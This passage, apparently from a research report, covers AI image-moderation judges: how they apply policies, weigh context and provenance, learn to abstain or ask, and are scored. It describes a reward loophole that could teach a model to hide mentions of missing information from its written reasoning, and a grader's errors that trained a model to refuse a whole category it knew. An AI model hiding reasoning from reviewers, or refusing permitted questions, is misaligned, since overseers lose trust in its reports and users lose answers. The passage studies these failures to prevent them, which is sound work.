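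Judges changed fewer verdicts than they should have when given new rules. The researchers wrote two variants of their ordinary definition of "unsafe", which allows neutral information on sensitive subjects. One made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, including a question about where to find help. On the multilingual prompts, these variants should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5 percent.

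The judges also scored about as well without a definition as with the ordinary one. A platform that tests a judge on a conventional policy therefore can't tell whether the judge is applying that policy or the one it learned in training.

### Why a judge can accept a fact and resist a rule

Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by splitting a verdict into two steps. The judge first works out what the content is, including its subject and severity, and then applies the policy to that description. The verdict on content *x* under policy *s* is *g*(*h*(*x*), *s*), where *h* is the first step and *g* is the second. Training gives the judge expectations at both steps, but those at one step can be much stronger than those at the other.

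For example, suppose a judge gives a new slang word a 50 percent chance of being harmful, then receives an explanation that is ten times as likely if the word is harmful as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 91 percent. But if the judge starts out 99.9 percent sure that sexual content is unsafe, and a policy gives it equally strong evidence that such content is safe here, it will still be 99 percent sure that the content is unsafe. The researchers expected judges to behave roughly this way, though they don't claim that models do this arithmetic.

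Two more tests support this explanation. In the first, the policy defined only ball sports as unsafe. Most judges applied this unfamiliar rule correctly. But on prompts about harmful subjects, which the rule allows, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15 to 45 percent wrong. In the second, the researchers kept the two variant definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2. The judges then followed the variants more than twice as well. They could evidently understand the definitions, but seem to have fallen back on what they had learned about safety when the labels mentioned it.

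A purpose exception works only if the judge both accepts the context and applies the exception. A judge may accept that a surgeon posted the torso picture and still remove it, because it has learned to treat nudity with an open wound as unsafe. This is probably less of a problem for medical teaching, which many policies allow, than for an unusual exception such as nudity in performance art. The study did not test such exceptions on images, but a platform could try the same remedy by asking the judge to sort posts into neutral categories and leaving the word "unsafe" out of the prompt.

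Asking is also less useful if the judge ignores answers. The earlier expected loss from asking, 1 + 6*q*, where *q* is the share of violators who lie, assumed that the judge always acts on an honest answer. If it acts on only a share *k* of the answers that should change its verdict, the loss becomes 1 + 6[1 − *k*(1 − *q*)]. If *k* is one-third, about the rate at which the judges in the study followed new definitions, asking beats deciding at once only if fewer than half of violators lie, compared with fewer than five-sixths when the judge always acts on honest answers.

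A judge that changes its verdict when a policy changes may only be reacting to the new wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges of AI agents and found that they reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of a policy as to real changes in what it allowed. A platform that tests whether a judge responds to a new exception should therefore also rephrase the old policy and check that the verdicts stay the same.

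### Context that changes people's judgements

Models have done better when the added context would also change an ordinary person's mind. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked people whether it was safe for a chat model to answer a harmful-looking question in a given situation. They described each situation using contextual integrity, a privacy theory about who passes information to whom and under what conditions. The situation had a large effect on people's judgements, one very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.0001).

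*CASE-Bench* has 450 questions, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's results page, seven older models agreed with the majority between 78 percent (GPT-4o) and 89 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. A model that ignored the context would answer both versions of a question the same way, so it would get one wrong whenever the majority judged them differently.

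Sun and colleagues found that commercial models differed from people mainly in the safe contexts. Under a rule that makes exceptions for purpose, the equivalent mistake is to remove the surgeon's picture even after reading the explanation.

CASE-Bench used text, but *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) ran a similar test with photographs. Each photograph contains something private and is paired with two situations, one where sharing it is appropriate and one where it isn't. Given only a short description of who was sharing the photograph, with whom and on what terms, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.97 and GPT-4o had 0.96. *MPCI-Bench* then turned the descriptions into stories in which someone needed the photograph to complete a task. GPT-5 fell only to 0.94, but GPT-4o fell to 0.81, mostly because it rejected about 30 percent of the appropriate uses.

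These scores are much better than those on RuleSafe-VL's context task. One likely reason is that MPCI-Bench's situations were easier to interpret. A language model wrote them to be clearly appropriate or inappropriate, and the tested models had to apply common privacy norms. In RuleSafe-VL, models had to work out how a stated purpose interacts with a platform's own rules.

### A newer test with pictures and changing rules

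*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests both skills together. Its judge reads a user's request, a picture and a set of rules, then chooses whether a chat model should help normally, help with a warning, ask for clarification or verification, or refuse.

Some of the tests combine two pictures with two purposes. In one, a user wants to use a lifting sling either to lift a load or to show in a lesson without a load, and one of the two pictures shows a damaged sling. Lifting with the damaged sling is dangerous, but showing it in the lesson is not. With the other picture, neither use creates a visible danger, although the judge should still tell the user to check the whole sling before lifting. The effect of the purpose depends on the picture, so a judge that has learned only "lessons are fine" or "damage is bad" will fail.

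In 60 sets, changing the request altered the risk differently for the two pictures. Neither of two small general models, Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, identified the risk correctly for all four combinations of picture and request in any of these sets. JudiAct, a judge that the researchers built from the 4B model, did so in 19 of them.

The improvement was larger when the researchers changed a rule. Their score combined how well the judge recognised whether the rules called for intervention with how often it chose the right action both before and after the change. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 17.7 percent and JudiAct scored 70.2 percent. When only the order or numbering of the rules changed, JudiAct chose the right actions in 88.9 percent of pairs.

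So a judge's resistance to new rules can change. But JudiAct's training and test data use the same 15 core rules, apart from targeted replacements, and the same pool of annotators. JudiAct might do worse on another platform's policy with exceptions it wasn't trained on.

### What different kinds of evidence can prove

Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge that readily acts on explanations will also act on false ones. Their judges were hardly affected by irrelevant explanations, which the researchers produced by shuffling the correct ones between prompts. But a violator's false claim about purpose is relevant to the case, so that result is little evidence that a judge would resist it.

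A judge can be more confident when evidence has a known source and a clear scope. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested this for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. They kept an action, such as a refund, the same and changed only the evidence of authorisation, such as whether permission was active, withdrawn or from a different person. Two of eight systems judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which applies a fixed list of content harms, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions because it wasn't built to check permission.

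A poster's explanation usually has no such source behind it. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by what they can prove about the poster's purpose, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can prove about purpose | What it can prove about origin |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from an independent third party | A lot, if they know why the person made this post | A lot, if they were present or hold the records |
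| The account's history | What the poster usually does | Little, unless the poster has published related material |
| A caption that every viewer can read | How the poster presents the picture to viewers | Little without a separate check |
| A private claim to the judge | Only that the poster made the claim | Only that the poster made the claim |
| A signed provenance record | Almost nothing | A lot about the file's recorded history |

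Whether an account's history or the caption is better evidence depends on the rule. If the rule concerns the poster's real motive, years of posts about wound care are better evidence than one sentence under a picture. If it concerns how viewers will understand the picture, the caption matters more. An account's history also can't settle the intent behind the latest post, since a teacher can post something cruel. Relying on it puts new users at a disadvantage, including a witness to a massacre who may have opened an account that morning.

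Third parties can be wrong or biased, and their statements help only if the platform accepts them. A police report did not help the father whom Google flagged, for example. The judge also needs evidence that a statement really came from the hospital or newsroom. In a post about AI models that refuse to help cybersecurity defenders, Scale Labs argues that authorisation should reach the model as a signal from the system, "not just text in a prompt". A moderation platform could similarly check a hospital's confirmation itself and pass the result to the judge separately from the poster's text.

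Demanding stronger evidence can hurt honest people who can't supply it. Suppose 30 of 100 unexplained pictures break the rules, and the losses are still 10 for a wrong removal and 20 for wrongly leaving a post up. If 60 percent of honest posters can find someone to confirm their purpose, and 2 percent of violators obtain a false confirmation, only about 1 percent of the confirmed pictures break the rules. Of the rest, 51 percent do, so the judge should remove all the unconfirmed pictures.

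The average loss is then 2.92, before counting the burden of asking. If the judge accepted private claims instead and half of violators lied, the average loss would be 3. These losses are almost equal, but the harm falls on different people. Accepting private claims leaves up 15 pictures that break the rules and removes none from honest posters. Requiring confirmation leaves up fewer than one on average, but removes 28 pictures from honest posters who have nobody to vouch for them, such as, potentially, freelance reporters or people whose colleagues would be in danger if they came forward.

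### How Content Credentials work

The best-known signed provenance records are Content Credentials. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. A record takes shape in these steps:

1. **Statements:** a camera, editing program or image generator lists facts about the file, such as when it created the image, what tool it used and what edits it made. The standard calls these *assertions*.
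2. **Fingerprint:** the software computes a *hash* of the image data, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the data.
3. **Signature:** the software gathers references to the statements and the hash into a *claim* and signs it with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a company or other signer.
4. **Later edits:** another program can add its own signed record and refer to the earlier one, so that the file carries a chain of records.
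5. **Checking:** anyone can recompute the hashes, use the matching public key to test the signature, and look up whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.

If all the checks succeed, the holder of the key signed these statements about this image, and nobody has altered either since. The statements can still be false or incomplete. For example, a camera's signed record of photographing a wound can be valid even if the wound is silicone. The signature usually belongs to the maker of the device or software, so it may not identify the photographer. The record includes the time and place only if the device recorded them.

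Missing credentials prove very little, because many images never had them and a screenshot or an upload can remove them. A judge that treated every image without credentials as suspicious would mostly be penalising people for their equipment or for how a website handles files.

A valid record also doesn't show why someone reposted the image. If a stranger downloads the surgeon's file and posts it to mock the woman, both copies can contain the same record and pass the same checks. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because the software signed the record before the stranger decided how to use the picture. The stranger's software could add a new signed record that includes a purpose, but the signature wouldn't prove that the stranger was telling the truth.

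A reliable record can still spare the poster the question about origin, as a successful web search does.

### Captions that make themselves true

A public caption can partly make its stated purpose true, which neither a signed record nor a private claim can do. Suppose the person who posts the torso picture secretly wants to shock people, but writes a clear and accurate caption about how the wound heals. Readers can learn from the caption whatever the poster's motive was. If the poster had told only the judge that the picture was for teaching, viewers would see an unexplained wound.

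Similarly, a caption that condemns a massacre still presents it to viewers as wrong, even if the writer doesn't mean it. The judge may therefore not need to detect insincerity when a rule concerns how a post presents violence, but it still does when the rule concerns the poster's motive.

However, a caption has to serve the purpose it claims. Nobody learns anything from the words "for educational purposes," so they are hardly better than a private claim. A caption also can't change facts about the past, such as where a picture came from. If a photo of a car crash is captioned as a massacre, the caption misleads everyone who reads it.

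A platform that asks posters about their purpose could use this difference by inviting them to answer in the caption. The surgeon would lose little by explaining the wound to everyone, as long as the explanation doesn't identify the patient. The stranger would have to publish a serious medical explanation under a picture he wanted people to laugh at, which would spoil much of the joke. He could still mock the woman in the comments or edit the caption later, so the judge would need to check the post again if the comments or caption changed.

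## How a judge can be trained to abstain or ask

The judge can invite the surgeon to explain the wound in a caption only if it notices that the explanation is missing. Many models miss such gaps too often, while others report gaps in posts that already include an explanation. Researchers have begun to train models to do better, but mostly on everyday questions about pictures and on text problems, not on moderation.

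### One picture, several contexts

Useful training examples keep the picture and the rule the same and change only the context. Under the small rule from earlier, with its exception for medical teaching and news, the torso picture gives several examples:

| What comes with the picture | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "Shared to teach surgeons how this wound heals" | Allowed |
| "Shared to laugh at her" | Banned |
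| Nothing | Underdetermined |
| "Uploaded from a phone on Tuesday" | Underdetermined |

Since the picture never changes, the judge can't succeed by learning that torsos are always banned. The last example stops it from learning that any added text is enough to decide a case. The training data also needs pictures without captions that the rule plainly allows, such as a healthy hand, or the judge may learn to abstain whenever there is no caption. For a rule that treats children and adults differently, other sets can vary the audience and keep the purpose the same.

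Research on text often creates such pairs by deleting information. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses one model to remove a critical fact from a maths problem and another to check whether the problem is still solvable. Image data needs a similar check, because a hospital's logo in a picture might still reveal the intent after the caption is removed.

A platform that wants many labelled examples may use a model to label them. *EARS* (2026), a study of multi-agent AI systems, first had people label a small set. The researchers then revised the labelling model's instructions until its labels matched the human ones often enough, for example 80 percent of the time. This precaution matters even more for an image judge, because if the labelling model overlooked missing context, the judge would learn to overlook it too.

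### Separating whether to ask from what to ask

In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) trained models to ask for facts missing from questions about pictures. For example, a driver asks whether driving in the left lane is allowed, but the answer depends on the country. Their dataset has 266 questions that each lack one fact and 266 versions with the fact added.

They also describe how to add irrelevant context. Adding "in Germany" to "Is this behavior legal?" supplies a missing fact, but adding "while wearing a blue jacket" does not. It can be hard to tell which facts are irrelevant. Another of their examples treats "during the afternoon" as irrelevant to whether a vehicle may park somewhere, but many parking rules depend on the time of day. For an image judge, the written policy determines which facts are irrelevant, so the people who add them need to know the policy well.

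The system has a *controller*, which learns from labelled examples whether to answer or ask, and a separately trained model that writes the question. An answering model then uses the reply. The question writer learns by reinforcement learning, which samples several questions for each picture and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score is the sum of five rewards:

| Reward | What it encourages | Value |
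|---|---|---|
| Similarity | A question like the one the researchers approved | Between −1 and 1 |
| Format | A well-formed question | 0.5 or −0.5 |
| Relevance | A keyword for the missing kind of fact, and specific phrasing | 0.3 for both, 0.1 for one, −0.1 for neither |
| Novelty | A question that is not generic or a repeat of the user's | 0.3, −0.1 or −0.3 |
| Ambiguity | A question whose answer would probably change the final answer | 0.5 or −0.3 |

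For the smallest model, removing the novelty reward reduced the measured effectiveness of its questions the most, from 0.248 to 0.107. Without that reward, the model tended to ask generic questions.

The researchers also tested the system on ClearVQA, a collection they had not used for training. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Method | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
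|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model chooses whether to ask | 1.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Always asks, with the trained question writer | 15.0 | 17.5 | 20.5 |
| Trained controller and question writer | 21.3 | 25.3 | 34.5 |
| Perfect controller, with the trained question writer | 30.5 | 35.8 | 41.8 |

For all three models, the trained system did better than always asking, and a perfect controller would have added another 7 to 11 percentage points. Even then, most final answers were wrong. Cao and colleagues conclude that the controller is not the main bottleneck, and that the quality of the questions and the use of the replies matter as much.

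However, the controller was weak on this collection and was right between 47 and 53 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would be. The published figures imply that the largest model's controller asked for more information on about 81 percent of ambiguous questions, but also on 75 percent of clear ones. A perfect controller gained 21 points over always asking by skipping every unnecessary request, so skipping a random quarter of those requests should have gained about 5. The system gained 14, possibly because it skipped the cases where asking would have done the most harm, but the results don't establish this.

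The experiment also leaves out much of what makes moderation difficult. The "user" was GPT-4o, which was shown the picture and wrote a plausible reply. Asked where someone was making a hand gesture, for example, it replied, "In Greece." GPT-4o had no access to the missing fact either, and unlike a real poster, it always replied and had no reason to lie. The questions were about facts of a scene, sometimes including local laws, rather than whether an image broke a written policy.

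Another weakness of the ambiguity reward, shared by ClarifyDelphi's reward, is that it favours a question whose answer changes the result, even if the new result is wrong. In the left-lane example, the untrained model answered that driving there was allowed. The trained system asked whether the road was two-way, was told that it was, and concluded that driving there was not allowed, without establishing which country the road was in.

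An image judge could avoid this problem if each training example came with a hidden story. A program could answer the judge's question from the story, then reward the judge only if its final verdict was the one the policy required.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

A model may notice that a fact is missing and answer anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward to prevent this:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5*e*

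Here *a* is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly, and 0 otherwise. The penalty *e* is the share of the written reasoning that comes after the model first mentions missing information. A second model reads the reasoning and marks that mention.

Suppose a model writes 20 sentences of reasoning, identifies a missing number in the fifth, and abstains at the end. Three-quarters of its reasoning comes after that point, so its reward is 0.625. If it had abstained after the sixth sentence, its reward would have been about 0.92.

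The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters each and one with 8 billion. About 60 percent of the training questions were unanswerable. The test used 500 school maths problems, some with a number deleted, and 500 questions from AbstentionBench. According to the results section, correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points on average, while the abstract gives a gain of 14.7 percent. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44 percent shorter. A simple penalty for long reasoning lowered accuracy by 9 points.

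The new reward's main advantage over rewarding only correct outcomes is that it better preserves the ability to answer. On AbstentionBench questions, excluding subjective questions and those with false premises, the smaller models' rate of correct abstention rose from 69 to 77 percent with the new reward and to 85 percent with the outcome-only reward. Accuracy on the answerable questions stayed at 72 percent with the new reward but fell to 69 percent with the outcome-only reward.

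The reward also has a loophole. If the model never mentions missing information in its reasoning, *e* is 0, so a wrong guess earns 0.5. The same guess earns only 0.125 if the model mentions missing information in the fifth of 20 sentences. A model could therefore learn to leave such mentions out of its written reasoning. The researchers considered a related problem, in which the model delays mentioning missing information, but found that models shortened their reasoning instead. A platform that wants reviewers to read a judge's reasoning should check whether the judge has stopped mentioning missing information.

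### Asking more often or in the right cases

As with the Arctic questions, a model that abstains or asks more often may be no better at recognising when information is missing. Suppose a judge asks about 60 percent of underdetermined posts and 20 percent of decidable ones, and a new instruction raises these figures to 80 and 40 percent. The judge now asks more often when facts are missing, but it also unnecessarily questions twice as many people who had already explained themselves.

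Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell cases apart from the willingness to respond. If *H* is the share of underdetermined posts on which the judge asks and *F* is the share of decidable posts on which it asks, then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* turns each share into a position on a bell curve. A judge that can't tell the two kinds of post apart has a *d*′ of 0. In the example, *d*′ is about 1.1 both before and after the new instruction, so the judge has become more willing to ask but no better at choosing when. If it asked about 80 percent of underdetermined posts and still 20 percent of decidable ones, *d*′ would be about 1.7.

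*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* applies this theory to refusals. The researchers gave 13 models eight kinds of instruction, each at three levels of detail, while keeping the users' requests the same. More detailed instructions made the models more likely to refuse but didn't reliably improve their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

One kind of instruction told models to clarify unclear requests first. A typical version said to ask one concise question if missing context could change which response was safe. Models asked for clarification in 47.4 percent of responses under these instructions, compared with 32.3 percent under the others. The average *d*′ was 2.28, compared with 2.46 for instructions to answer first.

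The study calculated *d*′ from refusals and counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so a model that sensibly questioned someone about an unsafe request would lower its score. The result therefore doesn't show that the clarify-first instruction made models worse at recognising when to ask. The study also didn't measure whether the additional questions went to the users whose requests were unclear.

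Training can help a model choose when to ask, at least on familiar material. On Cao and colleagues' dataset, the largest model initially asked for clarification on about 38 percent of the incomplete questions and 19 percent of the complete ones. After training, the controller asked on about 83 percent and 43 percent, which raised *d*′, a measure of how well it distinguishes the two kinds, from about 0.6 to 1.1. The test had only about 40 questions of each kind, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. On ClearVQA, *d*′ was only about 0.2 after training.

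The study by Tsvilodub and colleagues is stronger evidence that training helps. Both before and after training, their models were instructed to abstain when information was missing, so training added to whatever the instruction achieved. Accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that the models did not simply abstain on everything.

But training doesn't always help. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a small model learned to choose the correct legal holding from a list, or to abstain if the list didn't contain it. Adding a stronger model's probabilities to the training made the small model abstain more often, but no more accurately when the correct holding was absent.

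### How a dozen bad grades can remove a category

A judge can also abstain too often after training. In one comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues, a model trained with their reward still abstained on 18.4 percent of answerable questions. An alternative method, which reads the model's internal activity to decide when to stop it, abstained on 33.3 percent.

The average can also hide a severe problem in one category. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a rejected answer. In some runs, the grader was another language model with a strict threshold.

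The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that one model had answered correctly, but the grader rejected 11 of these answers. After training, the model refused to name 98 percent of the 187 other former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94 percent of those it had refused to name.

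To check the cause, the researchers copied a more lenient grader's decisions and changed only the grades for the 12 correct answers. The model refused to name 5 percent of the capitals it had known when the copied grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90 percent when it rejected them all. A majority vote of five graders didn't solve the problem, because the graders tended to distrust the same answers.

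Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the loss. Similarly, a grader that wrongly rejected verdicts on a dozen surgical photographs might train an image judge to abstain on most medical pictures, while the judge's overall abstention rate looked normal. The experiments used text and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the effect might be smaller for a large image judge. But a platform can easily check by measuring abstention separately for each subject and purpose.

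Yue and Vance's solution was to reward the model for giving the answer that most of its own earlier attempts agreed on, and for abstaining when the attempts disagreed. This worked almost as well as grading with the correct answers and preserved about nine in ten of the former capitals. But it doesn't suit cases where the intent is unknown. For the torso picture, every attempt might make the same assumption about the poster, and the method would then reward the judge for a confident guess.

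### Examples that the grader will not grade

A grader may also abstain, and the simplest response is to discard the example. For instance, *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) describes a training method that excludes a response if its format is invalid, even when the numerical answer is correct. Discarding examples is reasonable if they are otherwise like the rest, but if the grader abstains when context is missing, discarding those examples removes exactly the cases from which a judge could learn to abstain.

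Suppose a platform has 1,000 training posts, of which 300 are underdetermined and 700 are decidable. The grader declines to grade 240 of the underdetermined posts and 35 of the decidable ones. If the platform discards every ungraded post, 725 remain, and only 60 of them, or 8 percent, are underdetermined. The grader gave verdicts on all 60, so the judge learns from them to give a verdict on posts where it should abstain.

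*MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests AI judges of responses to pictures and text, provides evidence that discarded cases can cluster in particular categories. The researchers let the judges return "N/A" when they couldn't evaluate a response, excluded those cases from the scores, and reported their rates separately. In some categories of altered examples, some judges returned "N/A" more than half the time. A training pipeline that discarded the same cases would lose most of the examples in those categories.

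Scoring every ungraded example as zero would create a different bias. The judge would get no credit for correct verdicts that the grader couldn't assess, so it might learn to avoid the whole category, as Yue and Vance's models did when their grader rejected correct answers.

Other training methods keep ungraded examples without treating them as failures. *VICT* (2026) adjusts rewards for individual steps in a task, but uses the basic reward if the evidence for an adjustment is missing or ambiguous. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two models match business records, and the system uses a match as a training label only if both are confident in the same one. It labels a record "no match" if neither model selects a match with enough confidence, and sets disagreements aside for review. A request that fails for technical reasons never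 counts as "no match".

An image pipeline could give a post a provisional "underdetermined" label when two graders abstain because context is missing. People would still need to check some of these labels in every category, since both graders might make the same mistake.

### A training recipe for an image judge

The following recipe is an inference from these results, not a method that any of the studies tested as a whole:

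1. For each picture and rule, write versions with different purposes and audiences, one without context and one with irrelevant context. Include pictures that the rule allows or bans whatever the purpose.
2. Have people who know the policy label each version with a verdict or as underdetermined, and record the missing fact. Use a separate label for policy gaps.
3. Train the judge on these labels before using reinforcement learning. *Abstain-R1* follows this order, so that the model has some skill at abstaining and explaining what is missing before it faces a strict grader.
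4. Train the question writer separately. Answer its questions from a hidden story, let some simulated posters lie or stay silent, and reward the correct final verdict instead of any change.
5. Send examples that the grader won't grade to people, and keep those they confirm as underdetermined. Check the grader's rejections in every category, including the small ones.
6. Test the judge on rules and purposes that it didn't see in training. For each category, measure how often it abstains or asks on decidable posts as well as on underdetermined ones.

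The simulated posters are the least certain part of this training method. If too few of them lie, the judge will learn to trust explanations it should doubt, and if too many lie, it will learn to ignore honest surgeons. A platform could estimate the right share of liars from past appeals where it was able to check the poster's claims, although posters whose claims are easy to check may be more honest than the rest.

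## How to score verdicts, questions and abstentions

A platform that has trained a judge to abstain and ask still has to check whether the judge does so in the right cases. Accuracy, the share of all cases in which the judge gives the right verdict, does not credit abstentions, so it can be higher for a judge that guesses than for one that abstains when a fact is missing.

### Three judges and 100 cases

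Suppose a platform tests three judges on 100 pictures. Of these, 60 are decidable and 40, like the torso picture, are underdetermined. The testers know the story behind every picture, so they can check every verdict.

- **Judge A** always decides. It is right on 54 of the decidable pictures and, by luck, on 20 of the underdetermined ones.
- **Judge B** always abstains.
- **Judge C** abstains on 30 of the 40 underdetermined pictures and on 6 of the 60 decidable ones. It is right on 50 of the 54 decidable pictures it judges and, by luck, on 5 of the other 10.

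Judge A has an accuracy of 74 percent and Judge C only 55 percent, although A gives 26 wrong verdicts and C gives 9.

Another score, macro-F1, measures how well a judge tells the two kinds of picture apart. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for each kind. Each F1 score is 2*h*/(2*h* + *f* + *m*), where *h* is the number of pictures the judge correctly treats as that kind, *f* is the number it wrongly treats as that kind, and *m* is the number of that kind it misses.

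| Judge | F1, decidable | F1, underdetermined | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120/(120 + 40 + 0) = 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 |
| B | 0 | 80/(80 + 60 + 0) = 0.57 | 0.29 |
| C | 108/(108 + 10 + 6) = 0.87 | 60/(60 + 6 + 10) = 0.79 | 0.83 |

Accuracy would be misleading even for this sorting task. If only 10 of the 100 pictures were underdetermined, a judge that always decided would sort 90 percent of the pictures correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47.

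However, macro-F1 ignores the verdicts themselves. Judge C would score 0.83 even if every verdict it gave were wrong.

### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases on which a judge gives a verdict, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. Judge A has a coverage of 100 percent and a selective risk of 26 percent. Judge C has a coverage of 64 percent and gets 9 of its 64 verdicts wrong, a selective risk of 14 percent. Judge B gives no verdicts, so its selective risk is undefined.

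If a judge reports its confidence, the platform can trade coverage for lower risk. Suppose A and C are the same model, but the platform accepts every verdict from A and only the more confident ones from C. With a still stricter threshold, the model becomes Judge D, which gives verdicts on only 20 decidable pictures and gets them all right. The *risk–coverage curve*, which plots selective risk against coverage, would then pass through three points: 0 percent risk at 20 percent coverage, 14 percent risk at 64 percent coverage, and 26 percent risk at 100 percent coverage.

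If the platform reports only selective risk, Judge D looks perfect, even though it abstained on 40 pictures that had enough evidence for a verdict. The 20 pictures it did judge might all be healthy hands and beheadings, which are easy to judge under most policies. A fair comparison therefore tests two judges on the same pictures and compares their risk at the same coverage.

A point on the curve can also be wrong if the platform estimates it from a small sample. Jung and colleagues tested this on comparisons of summaries, with a target of 90 percent agreement with people. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever it reported at least 90 percent confidence covered 89.6 percent of the comparisons but met the target in only 42 percent of 1,000 random trials. Choosing the GPT-4 threshold that just met the target on a calibration sample covered 57.7 percent and met the target in 47.5 percent of trials.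 The researchers' method, which allows for sampling error and uses several models, covered 55.7 percent, only two points less, and met the target on new cases in 90.8 percent of trials.

### A penalty for wrong verdicts

To rank judges with different coverage, a platform has to decide how bad a wrong verdict is compared with an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a rule based on a confidence threshold *t*:

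- **Right answer:** 1 point
- **Abstention:** 0 points
- **Wrong answer:** −*t*/(1 − *t*) points

A judge that answers with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*). This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A judge that is 80 percent likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At 70 percent, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with *t* equal to 1 − *c*.

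The table applies the rule to the four judges.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 55 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 48 | 0 | 46 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 28 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −160 | 0 | −26 | 20 |

Judge C outscores Judge A once the penalty exceeds about 1.1, equivalent to a threshold of about 0.53. At a threshold of 0.75, Judge A scores lower than a judge that never answers, and at 0.9 the very cautious Judge D scores highest of the four. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with a fixed penalty gives only one point on the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The same applies to scoring, so a platform should report scores at several thresholds, including one that matches the harm it expects from a mistake.

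Most tests of language models have no such penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

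In a test of a simple safeguard, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer seeking a high rank on an accuracy leaderboard would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the instructions, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Stating the penalty would also test whether a moderation judge becomes more cautious when the platform raises it. The rule gives the judge a reason to abstain, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

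When the missing fact is intent, this scoring can also reward a judge for guessing. Suppose 80 percent of unexplained torso pictures break the rules and the judge has learned this. At a threshold of 0.75, removing 100 of them earns 80 points for the correct removals and loses 60 for the 20 wrong ones. The judge gains 20 points, although it has no evidence about any individual poster and wrongs 20 honest ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that its definition of an error doesn't cover cases that depend on context outside the prompt and response.

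A platform could make abstention the only right answer on underdetermined pictures, giving 1 point for abstaining and −3 for any verdict. Judge C would then earn 80 points for its correct verdicts and abstentions and lose 42 for its 14 mistakes. Its total of 38 would be lower than the 40 Judge B would earn by abstaining on every picture. It is safer to report the penalty score on decidable pictures separately from how well the judge recognises underdetermined ones.

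### When more than one label is reasonable

Some pictures, such as the performance artist's, have no single right label even for testers who know the full context. Test designers usually require each rater to choose one verdict, then count the majority verdict as correct.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show how this can favour the wrong judge. They recommend *response-set ratings*, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose ten raters see the performance artist's picture, and seven choose "remove" and three choose "keep". There are at least two explanations:

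- **Every rater finds both verdicts reasonable.** The response sets then contain "remove" 100 percent of the time and "keep" 100 percent of the time.
- **Every rater accepts only one verdict.** The figures are then 70 and 30 percent.

The researchers measure a judge's error as the sum of the squared differences between the judge and the raters on each answer. If every rater accepts both verdicts, a judge that also accepts both has an error of 0, and one that accepts only "remove" has an error of 1. If each rater accepts only one verdict, the ranking reverses: the first judge has an error of 0.58 and the second 0.18. The raters' forced choices are the same in both situations, so they can't show which judge is better.

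Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as relevance and toxicity. They measured how well each judge matched human decisions about what to filter and human estimates of how common a property was. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen using response sets.

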